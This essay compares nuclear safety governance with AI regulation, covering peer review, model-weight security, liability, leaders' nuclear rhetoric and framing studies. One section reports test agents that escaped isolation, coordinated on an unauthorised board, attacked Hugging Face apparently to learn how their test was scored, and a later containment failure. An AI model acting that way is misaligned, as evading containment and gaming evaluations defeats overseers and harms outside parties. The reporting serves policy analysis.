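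Competitors seldom give each other this kind of access. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why the utilities did. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, so each company depended on the worst operator in the industry. Congress had also made the utilities share the cost of large accidents. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, up to a limit that now exceeds $150 million per reactor. The utilities also had little to lose by helping each other, because they mostly served different customers.

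Peer pressure had limits. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant did not improve enough. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. INPO's opinion had much more influence once the regulator had shown that it would close a plant.

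AI companies share some of this interest. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them, and the public might not distinguish between companies. But no law makes Google pay for an accident at OpenAI, and because AI companies sell similar products to the same customers, one may gain from another's disgrace. An engineer visiting from a rival could also learn how a model was trained, which is worth far more than a utility's maintenance routine.

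These obstacles don't rule out an INPO for AI, but they suggest a different design. The inspectors could be permanent staff who are barred from leaving to work for a competitor, and the group could share descriptions of failures without revealing the training methods behind them. The standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to launch might do some of this. But it would still lack the support of a regulator with the power to order shutdowns, which INPO had from the beginning.

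### Was the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot"?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the outside world. An investigation by METR found that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attacking agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

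A warning shot is a deliberate miss, but nobody at OpenAI intended this attack, and the agents broke into a real company. The phrase also makes the event sound like something that happened to OpenAI. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

If the phrase means an event like the one at Davis-Besse, it fits better. The stuck valve at the Ohio plant was a good warning because the same sequence of events could recur at a plant running at higher power. The failure of isolation in July could likewise recur with more capable agents or a more important target. METR's finding about motive makes the warning more specific, because it is evidence that agents may break rules to get a good score and much weaker evidence that they would attack people for reasons of their own.

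Davis-Besse also shows that a warning is useful only if people act on it. OpenAI responded to the July attack by pausing some of its training for two weeks in August, but this did not prevent another failure of containment in September, when one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. By November it was training frontier models without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

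It is unclear whether California's law required a report of the July attack. The law's exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would evade its controls. The answer also depends on whether using an unauthorised message board counts as deceiving the developer, and whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law initially leaves that judgment to the company, which has an interest in the outcome. A reactor operator has less discretion, because many of its duties begin when a particular safety system starts up.

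### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without its safeguards or the developer's monitoring. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
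| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Nuclear regulators use the same method. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons and inside help, and sends mock attackers to test the guards. But its rules explicitly exempt operators from defending against attacks by foreign enemies of the United States, which is the government's job. Foreign intelligence services are among the most likely serious thieves of AI companies' model weights. Dividing responsibility the same way for AI would therefore leave the hardest part of protecting model weights to the government, which has so far taken on little of it.

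The state laws require large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to do what they have described, but they do not set a minimum security level. From 2028 Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit, but a company that promised only level 2 could pass by meeting that level. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to count as a large developer.

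For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues studied how American regulators and industry bodies enforce security rules for nuclear plants, chemical works, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. They also interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the cybersecurity field. The schemes that worked had a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and real penalties. Where one of these was weak, more companies failed to comply.

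They offer four options for AI. Congress could create a regulator that inspects developers and tries to break into their systems. The government could buy AI only from developers it has authorised, or the industry could certify its own members. The weakest option is voluntary cooperation, in which the government shares intelligence and helps companies vet their staff. They rate the regulator highest for security and compliance but expect it to burden companies most.

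They do not choose between the options, because they think the choice depends on how dangerous frontier AI will become. They point out that the nuclear and electricity industries offer precedents for how a private company's poor security could cause great harm, while AI has few. This shortage of precedents is a fair reason for caution about a full nuclear-style regime, but a weaker reason to rely on voluntary measures. A company has little incentive to pay for protection against harm that would fall mostly on others, and if weights are stolen before Congress passes a stricter law, nobody can recall them.

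Congress let the law behind federal security standards for chemical plants expire in July 2023, and inspections stopped. A regime for AI would need legal authority that stays in force after the initial alarm fades.

### What cyber insurance suggests about AI liability

Some people would rather rely on lawsuits than on inspectors. They argue that developers who had to pay for the harm their models cause would buy insurance, and that insurers would demand good safety practices in return for lower premiums. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff tested this argument against the record of cyber insurance and concluded that cyber insurance did little to improve security.

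Insurers had trouble working out which precautions prevented losses, because attackers kept changing their methods and victims did not share the details. Many insurers relied on short questionnaires instead of inspections, and an insurer that asked for more could lose the customer to a less demanding rival. Insurers put much of their effort into supplying victims with lawyers, investigators and public relations advice after an attack, which limits the insurer's costs but does not stop the next attack.

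Fear of lawsuits also made it harder to learn from attacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on interviews with people who respond to data breaches. Lawyers often ran the investigations so that the findings would stay confidential in court. Some told investigators not to write a final report, or not to recommend improvements, in case the documents helped someone suing the company. This could leave the company without a list of what to fix.

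Insurance has sometimes encouraged precautions in both fields. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many insurers began to require backups and a second proof of identity at login. They could do this because ransomware was common, the losses fell on them, and the precautions were easy to check. Nuclear insurance also supports safety, because INPO's assessments affect what a plant pays. It helps that there are few reactors, they resemble each other, and experienced engineers inspect them.

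An insurer of frontier AI would have no long record of losses, its few customers would replace their products every few months, and one flaw could produce claims against several of them at once. A catastrophe could also cost more than any insurer could pay. Liability may still make developers more careful about frequent, moderate harms, for which insurers can collect data, but it is a poor substitute for inspection when the feared event has never happened.

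The Institute for Security and Technology regards liability as the backstop that would enforce the other duties in OpenAI's federal proposal, but complains that OpenAI states it only as a general principle. Illinois legislators have considered limiting liability instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer whose carelessness caused a disaster could therefore avoid liability by publishing these documents, even if they did nothing to prevent it.

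A narrower protection would do more for safety. Under CIRCIA, a plaintiff cannot use a company's incident report as evidence against it, but can still sue over the incident and prove the case from other records. SB 315 exempts reports from public records requests but has no similar rule for the courts. If an AI company's lawyers expect every candid report to be used in court, they will probably advise it to write as little as possible.

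## Who makes the comparisons, and whether they persuade

The people who run AI companies openly compare AI to nuclear weapons. Writers have also likened it to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison has won, as she writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* in War on the Rocks. The people who use it have very different aims.

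### Company heads

Elon Musk, who founded an AI company in 2023, wrote in 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. At the South by Southwest festival in 2018, he said that nobody would let just anyone build nuclear warheads and argued that a public body should therefore oversee AI.

Sam Altman has used nuclear history to express ambition as well as restraint. He made his best-known nuclear comparison when he proposed a body like the IAEA for AI, but he had also described the Manhattan Project as an effort on the scale OpenAI aspired to, according to a 2023 New York Times profile.

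Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Richard Rhodes's history of the Manhattan Project, to his staff and has compared himself to the physicist Leo Szilard. Both details come from a September 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval translated into Russian. Szilard wrote the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. In July 1945 he organised a petition against using the American bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. The comparison suits Amodei because Anthropic builds a technology it considers dangerous, partly for fear that less careful people will build it first.

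Amodei was writing about the future when he compared the most powerful AI models to weaponizable nuclear materials. His sentence begins "There may come a time, perhaps relatively soon", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an otherwise hostile article. The Foreign Affairs essay omits this qualifier and says he describes the models that way, and Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary, repeats the claim. A reader of the shortened version would think he was asking for bomb-style controls now, not rules like those for aircraft.

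### Officials

On 30 June 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told an Amazon conference that it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, a report by the news agency AFP, described his remarks as a tacit defence of the export controls on Anthropic's models, which the government had only partly lifted by then.

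The prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), does not mention those controls. Most of the speech is about getting AI into the CIA faster. Ratcliffe wanted to give new tools to "every officer in every position" and said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach. No government distributes nuclear weapons that way. He used the comparison to present AI as decisive for national power, but left out the strict custody of nuclear warheads.

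President Trump and the Department of Energy have repeatedly called American AI development "Manhattan Project 2.0", according to Angry Planet's *The ‘AI as Nuclear Weapons’ Obsession*, yet Trump has also called fears about AI a hoax.

In an interview reported by ABC News (*Gov. Pritzker*, 2026), Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said AI needs regulation because it is "dangerous on the level of nuclear weapons". He called for national rules and cooperation with allies but rejected Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, arguing that AI already exists. But the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbade most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, which also already existed. For most countries, the treaty is therefore a precedent for something closer to Sanders's policy than to Pritzker's.

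Ten days later, Pritzker opened an essay with that treaty. *March Us Toward the Summit, Not the Chasm* (Pritzker, 2026) asks for a federal plan that starts from the Illinois law on audits and incident reports, and for talks with adversaries as well as allies. The treaty is relevant to the talks, but the case for audits doesn't depend on it, since Illinois has already required them without any international agreement.

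The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio went further at the UN Security Council in September. He called for frontier AI to be licensed like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and said that no company or state should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, according to *Cosa possono insegnarci le armi nucleari sulla regolamentazione dell'IA* (Rinaldi, 2026). Such a ban would be stricter than the NPT, which lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

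### The Foreign Affairs essay

Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda, who wrote the essay, are nuclear specialists at the Carnegie Endowment. Besides raising the usual objections about counting, private companies and AI's many uses, they question the assumption, shared by most people on both sides, that nuclear governance was a success.

In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade. There are nine today, and many people credit the NPT and its inspectors. LaRoche and Panda give other reasons. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their programmes because the United States threatened to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland were put off by the cost. Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies, and South Africa dismantled six warheads as apartheid ended. The countries that were determined and could withstand pressure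 (India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) all got the bomb.

This is a useful correction, but it separates the treaty from the pressure too sharply. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while Washington was pressing it to give up its programme, so the treaty gave Washington a definite goal to press for and gave inspectors a way to check the result. LaRoche and Panda also say that Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's programme. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the secret enrichment work ended only when inspectors had the equipment destroyed after the 1991 war.

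The United States could threaten South Korea and Taiwan over their nuclear weapons programs because they relied on it for protection. In AI, it has similar leverage over countries that need American chips or access to American models, but much less over China, the country that most proposals for an AI treaty are about.

LaRoche and Panda also doubt that treaties and hotlines explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. A Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. Pritzker credits negotiation and a shared fear of destruction with preventing nuclear war. Kennedy and Khrushchev did negotiate an end to the crisis, but they might not have had the chance if a pilot or a submarine officer had acted differently,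 and an AI policy cannot reproduce that kind of luck.

Another difficulty, according to LaRoche and Panda, is that AI has had no Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. They doubt that the escapes of AI agents in 2026 will create lasting pressure for oversight, because the incidents did little visible damage and were remote from most people's lives. They may be right about a worldwide regime, but California, New York and Illinois all passed laws without a catastrophe. This fits the advice the two give in the notes to their podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

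Rinaldi draws a modest proposal from the same history. The United States publishes the size of its nuclear stockpile, and Panda told Rinaldi that other countries notice what it does and often adopt it. Before using a risky AI system, the government could likewise publish which dangers it had tested for, the system's known limits, and what results would have stopped it from using the system. This would require no treaty or inspection agency. However, it would reveal little about private companies' models, and China has disclosed little about its own warheads in response to American openness.

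Other nuclear specialists have focused on places where the two technologies meet. Experts at a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) saw considerable room for policy on AI in the systems governments use to command nuclear forces. It is clear without an analogy that a mistake there could be disastrous.

### The charge of self-interest

When the heads of AI companies compare their product to a nuclear bomb, critics often accuse them of advertising, since a technology that powerful must be worth a great deal of money. Another common accusation is that they want rules that will burden their rivals.

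Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made the second accusation in October 2023. He wrote on social media that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis were attempting "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raised the same concern that year about licensing large AI models, a policy Microsoft and OpenAI supported.

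In his Washington Examiner article, the regulatory adviser Eric Miller applies the charge to Amodei's plan for mandatory testing. He argues that only rich companies could afford the tests, that complicated rules would be too much for a ten-person start-up, and that limits on open models would push customers towards companies like Anthropic. The start-up is a poor example, because Amodei's tests would apply only above a compute threshold that ten people could hardly afford to reach. The point about open models is better, because a small company may build its product on someone else's free model and would suffer if the government blocked that model's release.

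Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replies that economic interests also organised much of the backlash against warnings about AI. LeCun's employer was then giving away open-weight models that strict rules might have stopped. Zvi's reply is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only one side has an economic motive, but it doesn't show whether the warnings are sincere.

In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He cannot have invented the danger to sell ChatGPT. Musk's record is more mixed. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and that same month he incorporated a company to build one.

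Support for regulation is better evidence when it costs the speaker something. Let C be the effect of a rule on a company's profits, and R the value that the company places on reducing the danger:

a company that cares only about profit supports the rule if C > 0

a company that also cares about the danger supports it if C + R > 0

If C is positive, both companies support the rule, so observers can't infer their motives from their support. Observers can tell the companies apart only if C is negative. C also depends on how the rule affects competitors. A test that costs $10 million takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million, so the larger company might gain from the rule even though it has to pay for the test.

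Amodei writes that Anthropic supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Their heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which counts against the charge that the company was trying to crush start-ups. But the duties add little work for a company that already publishes safety reports, so supporting them is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a real burden. A stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, was a better test of that in 2024. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported it, although it would have covered his own company. The governor vetoed the bill.

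In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down its improvement of AI models, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis were among those who backed him, according to Mint's *AI ‘dangerous on level of nuclear weapons’*. A slowdown might appeal even to a company that cared only about profit, because if all the leading companies slow down together, each can spend less on computing without losing its place. Subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on similar reasoning, alleging an illegal agreement that would give them less for their money. A company that slowed down alone would give much clearer evidence of its motives. OpenAI paused training alone that autumn, but the pause lasted less than two weeks and followed a failure of the company's own containment.

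Pritzker relies more on employees than on their employers. He admits he is no expert on AI, but thinks people should listen when developers give up fortunes in pay and shares to warn the public. Mint names one of them, Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction by 2030. Such a resignation is hard to explain as advertising for the company.

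A sincere warning can still be mistaken. Szilard had nothing to sell when he warned in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He was right that a bomb was possible, but Germany never came close to building one.

### Rival comparisons

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who suggested to Jensen Huang that chips could be compared with enriched uranium, has also compared AI with the industrial revolution. A bomb has one use, whereas industrialisation changed almost every kind of work. On this view, a government should restrict particular dangerous uses of AI rather than take charge of AI as a whole.

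Horowitz and Kahn reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI to electricity and the combustion engine. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet because both took decades to spread through the economy. They oppose policies meant to keep powerful AI in few hands and would rather strengthen society's defences. Thierer prefers the model of American internet policy in the 1990s, when the government left companies free to experiment and mostly relied on existing law.

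These comparisons support light regulation less directly than their users suggest. Steam power was part of the industrial revolution, and exploding boilers killed so many people on American steamboats that in 1852 Congress required regular inspections and licences for pilots and engineers. Anyone who wants to license AI could cite that law. Britain's factory laws are a warning about delay, because Parliament passed the first Factory Act in 1802 but did not appoint professional inspectors until 1833.

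In 2024, LeCun mocked early AI regulation by comparing it to worrying in 1925 about how to control airliners that could carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He said nobody had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. That premise is hard to defend now that the AI agents of 2026 find software flaws and break out of test environments. The choice of 1925 also weakens his comparison, because in 1926 Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which introduced federal licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft. The government gained experience by regulating propeller planes and had a working system when jets arrived.

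Chakravorti (2026), writing in Foreign Policy, thinks people are too quick to compare AI to the Industrial Revolution and electrification. He prefers the comparison to nuclear weapons because their early years, like AI's, combined brinkmanship and market speculation with inadequate institutions. *Today’s AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), compares AI to nuclear winter, the slow cooling and crop failure that might follow a nuclear war, rather than to the war itself. It warns that treating AI like a sudden attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The nuclear winter comparison draws attention to gradual harms that an agency watching for a single catastrophe might miss.

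People can also agree about AI's importance and disagree completely about policy. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose arms control for AI, though they believe that AI could greatly increase a state's power. Ferguson shares that belief and wants a treaty with China because of it.

### Experiments on framing

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change people's views on policy is about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had nearly 500 people read about rising crime in an imaginary city. Half read that crime was a beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it, with identical statistics. When asked what the city should do, 74% of the first group suggested enforcement, such as more police, compared with 56% of the second group, who more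 often proposed social reforms. Hardly any readers named the metaphor as the part of the text that had influenced them.

Gerard Steen and two colleagues challenged this result in 2014. They ran four experiments with a similar text, adding a version that used no metaphor for crime. In two of the experiments they also asked people for their opinions beforehand. Support for enforcement rose after reading by about the same amount whichever version people read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that people's ideas about the proposed measures had changed since the first study, and that the effect reappeared once they updated the questions. The effect may be real, but it depends on such details, so it would be unwise to expect an 18-point effect from calling AI a bomb.

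Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arguments about AI in a survey of 2,000 American adults, published in 2019. One group read a nationalist case for keeping ahead of China, another read about the risks of an arms race, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read none of these. Respondents then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, or that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Those who had read about the risks agreed more with cooperation than with military investment. The other groups agreed with the two statements about equally.

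Those messages contained reasons as well as a frame, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the word "race". The survey also took place in June 2018, before most Americans had used a chatbot. People who have since used AI may be harder to persuade with a paragraph.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published a larger study in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is evidence against Afina and Lewis's complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems, at least among the public, though it doesn't show how politicians divide their limited time.

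None of these experiments compared how the nuclear analogy and a rival such as electricity affect support for a particular AI rule, and no published experiment appears to have done so. A good one would include a group that reads no comparison, as Steen's did. It would also cover several policies, because the nuclear analogy might increase support for an international inspectorate without changing views on incident reports.

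### The missing evidence about policymakers

The effect on policymakers matters most, but nobody appears to have measured it. The closest experiment is by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who worked with an AI policy organisation to email more than 7,300 American state legislators. Emails that told a story about AI attracted about as much interest as emails that offered expert information. The researchers measured legislators' attention, using clicks on links and interest in a webinar, but did not measure whether the emails changed votes.

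There are so few legislators that it is difficult to test directly whether a comparison persuades them. Suppose researchers gave half the members of Congress a nuclear comparison and the other half a different one, and about half of all members already supported the policy. Even if all 535 took part, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 12 percentage points. With all of the roughly 7,400 state legislators, it could detect a difference of about 3 points, but if only a tenth of them answered, the smallest detectable difference would be about 10 points. A comparison that changed 5% of votes could decide a close bill, but neither the experiment in Congress nor a state survey with that response rate would reliably detect it.

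Public statements give limited evidence of whether the comparison persuaded particular officials. Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, two months before the interview, so what he said in September cannot have persuaded anybody to pass it. Ratcliffe spoke 18 days after the government imposed its controls on Anthropic, but he said the comparison reflected conversations with the president's national security and economic advisers. If those officials used it among themselves, that would fit Khong's finding about Vietnam that leaders use analogies to think, and not only to win support for decisions. Historians would need records of what the officials said before 12 June to find out whether the comparison affected the decision made that day.
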